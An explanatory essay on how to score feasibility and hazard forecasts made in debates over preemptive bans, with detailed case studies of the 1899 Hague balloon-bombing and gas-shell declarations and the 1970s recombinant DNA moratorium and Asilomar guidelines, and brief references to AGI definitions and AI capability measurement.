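# How accurate were feasibility forecasts in debates over banning technologies before they existed?

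## What a feasibility forecast claims and how to score it

A preemptive prohibition is a ban or moratorium that its supporters seek before a technology exists or is widely used. A moratorium is a temporary halt, voluntary or legal, that leaves time for study or for writing rules. Most law on dangerous technology comes after an accident or a war has provided the evidence. People who want to act earlier have to rely on forecasts that the technology is coming soon. Their opponents also rely on forecasts, arguing that it is fantasy, decades away, or too useful to give up. Governments, scientists and campaigners have had this argument several times since 1899, and six of these debates produced forecasts that can now be compared with what happened.

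- 1899, balloon bombing and gas shells: most governments at the Hague Peace Conference accepted a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, and a ban on shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas.
- 1974, recombinant DNA: a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues worldwide to hold off on certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms.
- 1977, environmental modification: states began signing a convention, ENMOD for short, against the military or other hostile use of techniques that alter the natural environment, such as the weather.
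- 1995, blinding lasers: states added a protocol against lasers designed to blind permanently to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980. The Guide to Humanitarian Law dates its adoption to 13 October 1995.
- From 2012, autonomous weapons: human rights groups, and later many governments, sought a treaty on weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.
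- From 2023, frontier AI: researchers and campaigners called for a halt to, or a deliberate slowing of, the development of the most capable AI systems.

Recombinant DNA fits the definition loosely. Biologists could already do the experiments in 1974, but only a few laboratories had done them.

### Five kinds of feasibility claim

A feasibility claim answers one of five questions about a technology. Can anyone build it? By what date can it be built? Will it be useful to the people who would pay for it? Can its users control it, meaning aim it and limit its effects? Will it spread beyond whoever builds it first? People arguing over a ban tend not to distinguish these questions, and a listener who hears that a technology "is coming" may take that as an answer to all five.

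The answers often differ. An observer in 1950 who said that any industrial country could build a nuclear bomb, given time and money, was right about building. The same observer would have been wrong about spread if they had concluded that most such countries would end up owning one. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas estimates that states undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, most of which they abandoned. Maas also mentions electric cars, which competed well in the American market in the 1900s but then lost it, partly because buyers came to see the combustion engine as more masculine. An enthusiast in 1900 could have been right that electric cars worked and were useful, but wrong for about a century about how far they would spread.

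An official can consistently tell a legislature both that a weapon is too remote to bother banning and that it is too valuable to renounce, because a weapon can arrive late and still matter a great deal. When it will arrive and how much it will matter are separate questions, and the official may be right about both or only one.

A hazard forecast is a claim about the harm a technology would do if people developed or used it, and it is separate from all five. The 1974 argument over recombinant DNA was mostly about hazard, since nobody doubted that the experiments would work. Of the five, claims about control are the easiest to confuse with claims about hazard. A laser that blinds exactly the soldier its operator aims at does terrible harm under perfect control. Cloud seeding is out of its users' control if they cannot say where the rain will fall, but it may still hurt no one.

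Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, make a similar distinction when they weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness", which covers cruel injuries, indiscriminate effects and threats to stability. But they use "feasibility" to mean whether a ban can work, which depends on whether states can agree on a clear limit, keep to it and verify that others do, and on how many states have to join. A weapon may be easy to build and also easy to ban. Only forecasts about the weapon itself count as feasibility claims in the sense above.

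### Scoring a claim

Old forecasts are harder to score than they look. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found little to learn from it. Some forecasts were clear enough to check, such as a 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Others had dates but were too vague to check, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no accuracy threshold for "reliable." The forecasters rarely quantified their confidence, and most had little reason to expect anyone to check their forecasts later.

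Scoring a forecast begins with establishing who made the claim, exactly what they claimed, when, to whom, and with what deadline. The wording has to come from a document written at the time. A memoir is poor evidence because people who know how something turned out exaggerate how clearly they saw it coming. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, put this hindsight bias first among the distortions that spoil reviews of intelligence work. The audience matters because the same official may tell a newspaper one thing and a classified panel another.

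Each kind of claim is then scored separately as an overestimate, an underestimate, about right, or not scorable. A claim is an overestimate if the speaker expected more than happened, or expected it sooner, and an underestimate if the speaker expected less, or expected it later. In the same speech, a speaker can underestimate how soon a weapon will arrive and overestimate how useful it will be.

"About right" needs some tolerance, and a forecast's error can depend on whether you measure the level or the growth. The carbon dioxide forecast for 2000 missed the level by under three per cent, since instruments at Mauna Loa in Hawaii measured about 370 parts per million that year. But the level in 1972 was already about 327, so the forecast implied a rise of 53 when the actual rise was 43, an overestimate of nearly a quarter. Forecasts are scored here on what the speaker claimed, and this forecaster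 named a level, so the forecast counts as about right.

A verdict records which way a claim missed, but it is weaker evidence about the person who made it. Someone who gave a weapon a 30 per cent chance of appearing has not blundered if it appears. Tetlock and Mellers also describe two forecasters who read the evidence equally well but fear different mistakes. The one more afraid of missing a danger will miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms. Campaigners and weapons laboratories plausibly differ in this way. A forecaster's record also depends on how hard the questions were. "Not next year" is nearly always right about a new weapon, so a sceptic can accumulate correct forecasts by repeating it. Muehlhauser wanted to compare the experts with a naive method, such as extending the existing trend, but in most cases could not find one.

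### One claim and three ways it can go wrong

Suppose that in 2000 a defence scientist tells a parliamentary committee that weapon X, a truck-mounted beam that stalls engines, will be fielded within ten years. The forecast has a clear speaker, date, audience and deadline, but "fielded" is ambiguous. In 2008 one army lends two prototypes to a trial unit. In 2013 it issues the weapon to regular brigades, and in 2019 somebody first uses it in combat. If "fielded" covers the trial, the scientist was right. X was three years late if the word means regular issue, and nine years late if it means use in combat. The committee would most likely have understood regular issue, and on that reading the scientist slightly overestimated how soon X would arrive.

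A scientist who warns that X will arrive in the foreseeable future, without giving a deadline, can be proved right but not wrong, because the scientist can always ask for more time. A colleague who says that X will never work can be refuted by a single working X, but no number of years without one proves the denial. At any given time, then, undated warnings have either come true or are still pending, while denials have either failed or are still pending. "Never" can be scored as an underestimate once X exists, because it covers every date, but an undated warning can't be scored unless the context supplies a date. This alone will produce some excess of failed denials over failed warnings, regardless of the forecasters' judgment.

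Definitional shift is a change in what a term covers, which changes whether a forecast about it came true. Suppose that by 2010 people use the name X for a hand-held jammer that confuses a car's electronic key. Somebody can then claim that X arrived on time. If engineers instead come to reserve the name for a beam that stops tanks, the weapon of 2013 no longer counts as X.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI with something like human breadth, is a current example of a technology whose arrival depends on how it is defined. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper tested this claim against rival families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under definitions based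 on task performance, but failed under those based on stages of capability, a psychometric profile or efficiency in learning new skills. Under economic definitions, the answer remained open for lack of evidence that AI had replaced labour. Some researchers conclude that the arrival of AGI is the wrong thing to forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) accepts part of this objection and recommends that forecasters specify what they are predicting and track several capabilities instead of one threshold.

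Even a forecast with a numerical target can be hard to score, because the measure of progress can change. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, argues that a dated forecast needs a defined target, a measure of progress and a rule for what counts as crossing the threshold. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete half the time. Costa compared seven systems that METR had scored on both the old and the new version of its test. On a logarithmic scale, the slope between the two sets of scores was 1.206, so a doubling on the old version corresponded to an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. Seven systems is a small sample, and the lower end of the 95 per cent interval, 1.021, is close to 1, the slope at which a doubling on one version would correspond to a doubling on the other. Still,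 a forecast that AI would reach a given task length by a given date could succeed on one version and fail on the other.

Scorers should hold speakers to the definition they gave or, if they gave none, to the one their audience would have understood. As Muehlhauser points out, scorers can still judge a vague forecast if every reasonable reading leads to the same verdict. If the verdicts differ and no evidence from the time shows which reading was meant, the forecast can't be scored.

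A forecast is hardest to score when people believe it and act on it. If a ban stops a technology, a forecast of its arrival looks wrong even if it was right when made, which is called the counterfactual problem. Suppose the committee is alarmed, and governments ban X in 2004. By 2010 no army has it. The scientist seems to have overestimated, and the colleague who said X would never work seems right. Both judgments may be wrong, because the ban may be the only reason no army has X.

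Philosophers recognize that a forecast can prevent the outcome it predicts. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, quotes a case from 1963 in which an economist forecasts a wheat glut and a fall in price, farmers believe the forecast and use their land for other things, and the glut never comes. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001, which they say would not have happened if an intelligence officer had held usable information in advance. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts, as when a government fears a rival's version of a technology and pays to develop its own.

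One could try to settle such cases by asking what would have happened without the forecast. Harel objects that scientists cannot measure that, and proposes comparing two predictions of the same quantity, made by the same theory for different times. If the earlier prediction came true and the later one failed, and if belief in the later one led people to do something that was enough to make it fail, then the theory was self-defeating. This method suits wheat, which has a price every year, but a weapon first appears only once. The best available substitute is to ask whether power, range and cost were on schedule before 2004, whether states outside the treaty built X, and whether similar devices that the treaty allowed kept improving. If the prototypes were already years behind in 2003, the scientist probably overestimated, regardless of the ban. If a country that never signed put X into service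 in 2011, only a year late and with most other countries no longer working on it, the forecast was probably about right. Without such evidence, neither the claim nor the colleague's denial can be scored.

The available general rules for filling the gap conflict. Scharre and Lamberth observe that most successful bans have concerned weapons that were not particularly effective, which makes it more likely that X would have been ineffective. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas warns that when a state gives up a technology because of its risks or its cost, later readers may wrongly assume that it could never have worked.

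### The debates that people remember

The six debates are a small, non-random sample. Histories tend to cover debates that ended in a treaty or a famous failure. Maas complains that the failures of arms control are well remembered while unbuilt technologies get little attention. Examples of such technologies include radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned, and the ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned. Maas has separately described a working list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need proper study.

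Two groups of forecasts are therefore largely missing. When people warned of a technology that never arrived and no treaty followed, few historians had a reason to write about it, so some overestimates are missing. When a technology arrived that nobody had thought of banning, there was no debate to record, so those underestimates are missing too. Nobody knows which group is larger. If four out of six recorded warnings came true, we therefore couldn't assume the same odds for a seventh.

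The same selection happens within each debate, because writers like to quote the boldest prediction or the most embarrassing denial. Muehlhauser found this habit in arguments about long-range forecasting in general, where defenders list a few hits and critics list a few misses. Scoring both sides of the same debate, including speakers whose forecasts were unremarkable, partly corrects for this.

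## The Hague bans of 1899 on balloon bombing and gas shells

In May 1899 delegates from twenty-six countries met at The Hague, at the invitation of Tsar Nicholas II of Russia, to discuss limits on armaments and the laws of war. Their one model for banning a weapon by treaty was the St Petersburg agreement of 1868, in which nineteen states renounced small explosive bullets, which blew apart inside the body. Those bullets already existed, so nobody had to forecast their effects. The delegates cited the St Petersburg agreement in the preambles to their own declarations, but two of the weapons they banned hardly existed. No army had ever bombed an enemy effectively from the air, and none had a gas shell in service.

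### Crozier and the five-year limit

Russia proposed a permanent ban on discharging projectiles or explosives from balloons "or by similar methods". States would be giving up very little by agreeing not to bomb from free balloons, which drift with the wind. Royse (1928), in *Aerial Bombardment*, found only a few such attempts in 115 years of ballooning. The best known failed badly in 1849, when the Austrians besieging Venice released balloons carrying explosives and the wind blew some of them back over the Austrian lines.

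The dirigible, or steerable airship, looked more promising. Two French engineers, Renard and Krebs, had flown an electric one in 1884. By 1899 the Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont was flying small motor-driven airships over Paris, although one collapsed in the air that May. Count Zeppelin was building a much larger one in Germany. The main obstacle was the lack of a light, powerful engine, which also held back the aeroplane. The American government had given the scientist Samuel Langley $50,000 to develop an aeroplane.

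Captain William Crozier, the American military delegate, objected to a permanent ban because the delegates were "without experience in the use of arms whose employment we propose to prohibit forever". He accepted that nobody could aim a free balloon. In his official report, which the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026) quotes, he warned that its bombs might hit people with no part in the fighting and bring the attacker no advantage. But he thought somebody might invent a practical way of using balloons, and that a steerable airship might decide a battle. Like "all perfected arms", he believed, such an airship would confine destruction to the places that mattered. The humanitarian case against free balloons would not apply to it, so he proposed a five-year ban.

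A sub-commission voted for the permanent ban anyway, with France, Britain and Romania against. In the full commission, Crozier again argued against making the ban permanent. Colonel Gilinsky of Russia wanted it to last at least ten years, but gave way so that the vote could be unanimous. Later accounts of Crozier's part conflict. The Lieber Institute points out that A. Pearce Higgins, a commentator on the conferences, described him as trying strenuously to make the ban permanent, but the proceedings that Royse cites show the reverse. Crozier was also not speaking for a public audience, since the delegates had agreed to meet in secret, as Arthur Balfour told the House of Commons on 5 June 1899, according to Hansard.

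None of the speakers Royse quotes named a year by which a useful airship would be ready, but the ban's five-year term implied a forecast. That length makes sense only if the delegates expected that giving up bombing until about 1904 would bring no military disadvantage, and that giving it up for much longer might bring a considerable one. General Mounier of France came close to saying this when he suggested "5 years or even more" because better balloons might become a practical and lawful weapon.

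Not everyone shared the forecast. Auguste Beernaert of Belgium, who presided over the commission, recalled in 1912 that many delegates had thought steerable flight impossible. He said this thirteen years later, but his account fits Royse's description of civilian delegates who considered mechanical flight fanciful. Their disbelief made a permanent ban easy to vote for, since they thought it would prohibit nothing real. Most of the soldiers who took the airship seriously wanted to keep it, but General den Beer Poortugael of the Netherlands wanted the ban because he expected science to make such weapons real and foresaw gas being dropped on troops from balloons.

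### How the balloon forecast turned out

The delegates who wanted a short ban were about right on whether and when anyone could build a steerable airship. In 1902 and 1903 the French Lebaudy airship covered 60-mile stretches at nearly 25 miles an hour. Its successor, completed in 1904, passed the French war ministry's tests, which included a 130-mile flight with officers aboard. The French held bombing trials in 1905. The ban lapsed at about the same time. Royse gives the year as 1904. *The Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey* (1912), an editorial in the American Journal of International Law, gives 4 September 1905, which is five years from ratification instead of signature.

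The ban almost certainly stopped nobody, so the counterfactual problem hardly arises. Britain had not signed, so it was free to bomb the Boers from balloons in South Africa, but it used its balloons there to observe and to direct artillery. Russia and Japan were both bound by the ban when they went to war in 1904, but neither had a powered airship at the front, and the enemy would probably have captured any free balloon sent over its lines.

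The delegates overlooked the aeroplane. Royse found no mention of heavier-than-air craft in the proceedings, though he suspected that Langley's work was on Crozier's mind. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, within the ban's five-year term. Bombing from aircraft began in November 1911, when an Italian pilot dropped bombs from an aeroplane during Italy's war against Turkey in Libya. As a prediction of use in war, the five-year term would have been about six years too early. But delegates only had to think that the weapon might be worth having by then, and France and Germany plainly thought it was.

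Crozier's hopes for accurate bombing fared worse. In March 1912 a newspaper reported that a bomb from an Italian airship had landed in a street in Zanzour, near Tripoli, killing four people and wounding ten, all non-combatants. The journal's editorial repeated the story without vouching for it. By the end of the First World War, however, all the major belligerents had bombed enemy cities. Crews could steer to a target area and reach towns far behind the front, but they still could not reliably hit what they aimed at. Crozier had said only that a controlled airship might localise destruction, so this was not a failed prediction, but his argument for letting the ban lapse relied on overestimating how much control steering would give.

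For this reason, it is hard to agree with Jensen (2015), who argues in *Emerging Technologies and LOAC Signaling* (LOAC is the law of armed conflict) that the balloon ban was a premature attempt at regulation and that time showed the warnings of catastrophe to be ill-founded. This is reasonable if the warnings concerned only free balloons, but Poortugael was worried about what might follow them, and Russia's wording also covered "similar methods".

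Even the delegates' low opinion of the free balloon has needed some revision. Japan launched about 9,000 bomb-carrying balloons at North America from November 1944. Most never arrived, and the only fatal one killed a woman and five children in Oregon. The delegates would have expected roughly that performance. But Ukraine has recently sent cheap drifting balloons with satellite-positioning triggers against Russian oil refineries, and in December 2025 such balloons carried attack drones as far as Moscow. The delegates were right about the balloon's usefulness for any period they could reasonably have had in mind, but a permanent ban would also have depended on a forecast about all later technology.

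### The vote on renewal in 1907

When the second Hague conference met in June 1907, airships had been proven to work, and the debate had shifted to who would gain from them. France led in the air, with Germany developing quickly behind it, while Britain and the United States had negligible military programmes. Belgium proposed renewing the ban. According to the United Press Association's *The Peace Convention* (1907), thirty powers supported renewal in committee, five opposed it and nine abstained. Germany's support was conditional on unanimity, which France and Russia had already ruled out by voting against renewal. Of the 44 states, 27 adopted a new declaration, but France, Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan stayed out, and these included most of the states able to bomb from the air.

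By 1907 Britain had changed sides. In 1899 its military delegate had backed Crozier's time limit, and Britain was the only great power in Europe that did not sign even the five-year ban, as the magazine Cabinet (2003) points out. In 1907 the British delegation proposed extending the ban, and its delegate Lord Reay argued that land and sea were enough to fight on. The obvious explanation is that the navy protected Britain from attack by sea, but an airship could fly over the navy. Royse reads the vote this way, though he notes that the German jurist Christian Meurer was not certain that fear of invasion explained it.

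Russia, by contrast, asked for a permanent ban in 1899, after its own attempts at an airship had failed, but opposed renewal in 1907, when its programme was growing fast. Forecasts of who would benefit also followed national interests. The French delegate d'Estournelles de Constant argued that aircraft would protect small nations, which could not afford large fleets and armies. Most of the small nations disagreed and voted for the ban.

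Royse concludes that states give up only weapons that do not work. His whole book argues for this thesis, and votes are indirect evidence of motives. Still, the reversals by Britain and Russia are hard to explain as changes of opinion about what is humane in war. They suggest discounting a government's forecast about a weapon when the forecast matches what that government can build.

### Gas shells and Mahan's objection

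After failing to win support for a ban on new explosives, Captain Scheine of Russia instead proposed banning shells that spread asphyxiating gas. An Austro-Hungarian delegate objected that all explosives give off harmful gas, so Scheine limited the ban to shells made to spread asphyxiating gas. In the final text, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, which had no expiry date, states renounced projectiles "the sole object of which" was to diffuse such gases.

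Hull (1908), in *The Two Hague Conferences*, sets out the arguments. Supporters compared gas to poisoning a water supply. They predicted that gas shells fired into a besieged city would kill more non-combatants than ordinary ones, and thought suffocation a crueller death than a bullet. Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval delegate and historian, later an admiral, disagreed for three reasons:

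- Nobody had such a shell in practical use or had tested one properly, so delegates could not know whether it would be decisive, or whether it would injure men more than was needed to disable them.
- People had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel and treacherous too, and every navy now used them. Gas might prove more merciful than existing weapons or less.
- Delegates who accepted torpedoing an ironclad at midnight, and drowning four or five hundred men, had no consistent reason to object to choking men with gas.

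Andrew White, who led Mahan's delegation, was not persuaded. He wrote in his diary that torpedoes were used only against armed forces, whereas gas bombs might kill many women and children in towns. But he felt unable to overrule the experts. Mahan refused a personal appeal to make the vote unanimous. Britain had supported the ban, but then voted against it because the vote was not unanimous. The other states signed. Britain accepted the declaration in 1907, leaving only the United States outside it.

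On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. It was the first large attack with a lethal gas. The delegates had banned only a kind of projectile, so the ban's wording did not cover gas released from cylinders. The public did not care about this distinction. The Literary Digest's *Moral Aspects of Asphyxiation* (1915), published in America about six weeks later, treated the attack as a violation of the Hague ban. Gas shells came into heavy use later in the war.

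Mahan was correct that nobody had a tested gas shell in 1899. He did not forecast when one would arrive, so his timing cannot be scored. Both his supporters and his opponents assumed that gas would be delivered by projectile. They were wrong about the first major gas attack of the First World War, at Ypres in April 1915, when German troops released chlorine from cylinders.

People still disagreed about whether gas was inhumane after armies had used it. According to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological weapons, later defenders of gas relied on casualty figures. Britain officially listed 180,983 of its soldiers as gassed, of whom no more than 6,062, or 3.3 per cent, died. An American article of 1935 put deaths at 2 per cent of gas casualties and 24 per cent of those hit by bullets or shrapnel. These figures support Mahan's point that gas might be the more merciful weapon only if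 mercy is judged by survival. They leave out pain and lasting injury, and most of the soldiers they count had masks for much of the war. White's fear about towns went largely untested, because armies used gas mainly against each other's troops.

Mahan had also said that men could vote intelligently once a working gas shell existed, "and not before". States took up the question again in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas in war however it was delivered. By then, more than three years of gas warfare had provided the evidence Mahan wanted.

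### When an expiry date is right

If the forecast behind an expiry date is accurate, the ban ends just as the weapon becomes worth having. In 1899 the signatories gave up bombing from balloons, which none of them could yet do well. Once the ban expired, anyone who wanted to renew it had to persuade France and Germany to give up airships they had already paid for. If airships had taken twenty years to develop instead of five, renewal in 1907 would probably have been as easy as the original vote.

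Jensen sees the five years more favourably, as a legal pause that gave states time to study an unfamiliar weapon. The time limit also made the ban acceptable to states that had voted against a permanent one. When states revisited the question in 1907, France proposed adding the words "by any means whatsoever" to the existing rule against bombarding undefended towns, which extended it to aircraft, and the conference agreed. But states still did not agree about the weapon itself, and France and Germany had spent much of the pause building airships.

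The gas declaration had no expiry date and was still in force in 1915, but it did not prevent the gas attack that year. The Allies could denounce the attack as a broken promise, which was of some use to them.

The states that signed the 1907 balloon declaration replaced the fixed term with a ban that would last until the close of a third peace conference. The First World War intervened and no third conference met, so the declaration never expired. Neither the United States nor China has formally withdrawn from it. It had no practical effect on bombing in either world war, because it applied only if every belligerent was a party. In May 1942 the US War Department announced that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed".

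## Recombinant DNA: forecast hazards and promised products, 1973–1982

The molecular biologists who called for a pause in 1974 already had the technique that worried them, unlike the delegates at The Hague. Some scientists expected it to lead to new diseases and many expected new medicines and crops, but in 1973 there was no example of either.

### How gene splicing works

Most genes are stretches of DNA that carry the instructions for making a protein. Recombinant DNA is DNA that somebody has made by joining pieces from different sources, often from different species. By 1973 biologists could do this in five steps:

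1. Cut the DNA that contains the gene with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs. Some of these enzymes leave a few unpaired DNA letters at each cut end.
2. Use the same enzyme to open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that many bacteria carry in addition to their chromosome. Its cut ends match those of the first piece, so the two stick together.
3. Seal the joins with a second enzyme, which closes the ring with the new piece inside it.
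4. Mix the rings with bacteria, usually *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a common inhabitant of the human gut. A few bacteria take up a ring. If the plasmid also carries a gene for resistance to an antibiotic, a dose of that antibiotic kills the others.
5. Let the survivors multiply. They copy the foreign DNA every time they divide.

Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces the recombinant DNA method to a few Californian laboratories. In 1972 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, discovered that an enzyme called EcoRI leaves sticky ends on the DNA it cuts. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, then used EcoRI to join two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. With colleagues, they later put toad DNA into *E. coli*. Cohen, in *The Manipulation of Genes*, called such molecules chimeras, after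 the mythical creature that was part lion, part goat and part serpent.

The bacteria copied the toad DNA and made RNA from it. Cells use RNA as a working copy to build proteins, but this toad DNA does not code for a protein, so the experiment left open whether bacteria could make animal proteins. Many of the fears and nearly all of the hopes depended on the answer, because a bacterium that only copied a gene without using it would produce neither a toxin nor insulin.

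### From one worrying experiment to a moratorium

The worry began with an experiment that Paul Berg of Stanford planned in 1971 but never carried out. He intended to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to that of a virus that infects bacteria, and then to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object that this meant putting tumour-virus genes into a bacterium that lives in people. Pollack later called the state of such research a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment.

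Some reassuring evidence about SV40 already existed. The virus had contaminated early batches of polio vaccine given to several million people. In January 1973 about 100 biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to review the dangers of tumour viruses. According to Fredrickson, they found no evidence that any of the known viruses had caused a human cancer, and no sign that cancer rates had changed among the people who had received the vaccine. They agreed that a proper search would need more data.

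That June, Boyer described the new method at a conference in New Hampshire, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. The Academy gave the job to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, published a letter in the journal Science. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

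- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where they did not already have it;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

They also urged caution, but not a halt, in putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, because animal DNA often contains sequences similar to those of tumour viruses.

The hazard forecast behind the letter required several events in sequence. A laboratory would put a harmful gene into *E. coli*. The bacterium would escape, most likely inside a laboratory worker. It would then either settle in human guts or pass the gene to other bacteria that could settle there, and the gene would cause cancer or make an infection untreatable. The signatories wrote that new DNA "might possibly become widely disseminated" among people, animals, plants and bacteria. They gave no probability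 or date, and described their concern as a judgement of "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied with the moratorium, which lasted about seven months. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Compliance was easier than it would have been for an army because only a small number of laboratories could do the work, they knew each other, and most depended on the same few public funders.

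### Asilomar and the guidelines

About 150 scientists, including about 60 from outside the United States, met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, two British specialists in gut bacteria, presented experimental evidence that K-12, the *E. coli* strain used in most laboratories, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The strain had lived in laboratories since the 1920s, when it was taken from a Stanford Hospital patient. But Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for the participants to absorb such evidence.

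They talked at greater length about containment. The British biologist Sydney Brenner argued for building bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, so that safety would not depend only on filters and airlocks. On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained who might have to pay if a laboratory made somebody ill, and Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to agree on their own rules. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly that work should resume with safeguards. Four or five people opposed the final statement, among them Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg.

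*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched four levels of containment to four levels of estimated risk. Workers at the lowest level were to wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench, while those at the highest were to pass through airlocks and shower on the way out. The statement called for postponing three kinds of experiment: cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that made a potentially harmful product.

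The statement also contained three forecasts about the field. The organisers thought further research might show many of the hazards to be less serious or less likely than they suspected, and it did. They expected useful applications, though none existed yet. They also expected weakened strains of *E. coli* "in the near future", which would make the work safer by many orders of magnitude. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama had such a strain ready in 1976, but his forecast of how well it would work was less accurate. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015) reports an interview with the Harvard geneticist George Church, who retested strains that earlier biologists had disabled by removing a gene for making an essential nutrient. The disabled bacteria could live on what leaked out of ordinary *E. coli* when the cells broke open, and both kinds tend to end up together. The Asilomar organisers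 were therefore about right on building a weakened strain but overestimated how much control it would give them.

In June 1976 the NIH, the US government's medical research agency, turned the Asilomar scheme into guidelines. Laboratories it funded had to follow them, and companies mostly did so voluntarily. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, stopped some of the work for three months and later extended the halt to six. Members of Congress drafted several bills to regulate the research, but none became law. The NIH first relaxed the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978, then revised them every few months. In September 1979 its advisory committee voted to exempt most experiments with K-12. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, according to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg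 and Singer, 1995). Maxine Singer had helped to organise both the 1973 request to the Academy and the Asilomar conference.

### Who expected harm and who did not

Opponents of the research pressed harder after Asilomar. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff wrote to Science in June 1976 that nobody could take back a new form of life after releasing it. He thought it reckless to use *E. coli* as the host, because it lives inside people. A survey of opinion by the Federation of American Scientists in April 1976 described a school of scientists who saw real danger in the many things that might go wrong and were especially disturbed by the use of *E. coli*.

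Robert Sinsheimer, who chaired the biology division at the California Institute of Technology, objected on more theoretical grounds. He believed that evolution had kept the genes of bacteria apart from those of animals and plants, and that breaking this barrier might have effects nobody could foresee. He wanted the work confined to a few high-security sites. Unlike most forecasts in this debate, his depended on a factual claim that biologists could check, and they found that genes cross between distant species in nature. Berg and Singer say this is why the concern has largely disappeared.

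A third group, Science for the People, cared less about the exact hazard than about who would decide. Its members, who included working bacterial geneticists, asked in an open letter to the Asilomar conference for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Science for the People's *Gene Implantation* also argued that delay would do little harm, because the benefits would be worth as much in 25 years as in 20. This claim is about both timing and usefulness, and people who need a medicine in the meantime have reason to reject it. The history of growth hormone, described below, is an example.

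On the other side, the Harvard microbiologist Bernard Davis argued from natural selection that a bacterium carrying foreign DNA should lose out to its ordinary relatives outside the laboratory, because it spends energy copying the DNA and usually gains nothing from it. Anderson complained that the people writing rules about dangerous bacteria had little experience handling them. At Asilomar he asked the members of one working group to raise their hands if they had worked with microbes that could cause epidemics, and they had to admit that they had done very little such work.

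Watson changed sides in the debate. At the 1973 meeting on tumour viruses, a colleague suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable if the work helped control cancer. Watson objected that the people who died might have nothing to do with the research. He signed the 1974 letter, but on the second day at Asilomar he called for an end to the moratorium without the detailed restrictions then under discussion. Singer immediately asked what had changed in six months, and little had changed in the evidence. Watson later said the controls had made him spend a couple of years thinking about regulations instead of science. He turned out to be right that the experiments were safe, but this doesn't show much forecasting skill, because he had reversed his position with little new evidence.

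Berg told Grace that most of his committee believed the experiments carried little or no risk, but that nobody could put the risk at zero. He said this some forty years later, when he had good reason to remember it that way. David Baltimore, another signatory, gave a similar account much earlier, in an interview that the historian Sheldon Krimsky published in 1982. Baltimore said that in 1971 he had thought the chance of harm from Berg's SV40 experiment was small, though he could not argue that it was nil. Both accounts fit the cautious wording of the letter. Newspapers and opponents often overstated the letter by treating the moratorium as evidence that the leading scientists expected a catastrophe.

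### Falmouth and the polyoma tests

In June 1977 about fifty specialists, many of them in infectious disease, met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to assess whether recombinant DNA could turn the bacterium E. coli K-12 into a dangerous germ. They reviewed existing findings, including British trials in which volunteers swallowed large doses of K-12 and stopped excreting it within days. They also considered what a bacterium must do to start an epidemic: survive the stomach, attach to the gut wall, compete with the bacteria already there, do damage and spread to the next person. K-12 had lost several of these abilities during fifty years in laboratories, and one inserted piece of DNA would not restore them all. The participants concluded that laboratory manipulation could not make K-12 an epidemic pathogen.

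Their conclusion covered only K-12 itself. If a plasmid moved from K-12 into the hardier *E. coli* in a person's gut, K-12's weakness would no longer matter. Several participants thought the question of transfer remained open, and critics of the NIH repeated the point when the agency later cited Falmouth as a reason to relax its rules.

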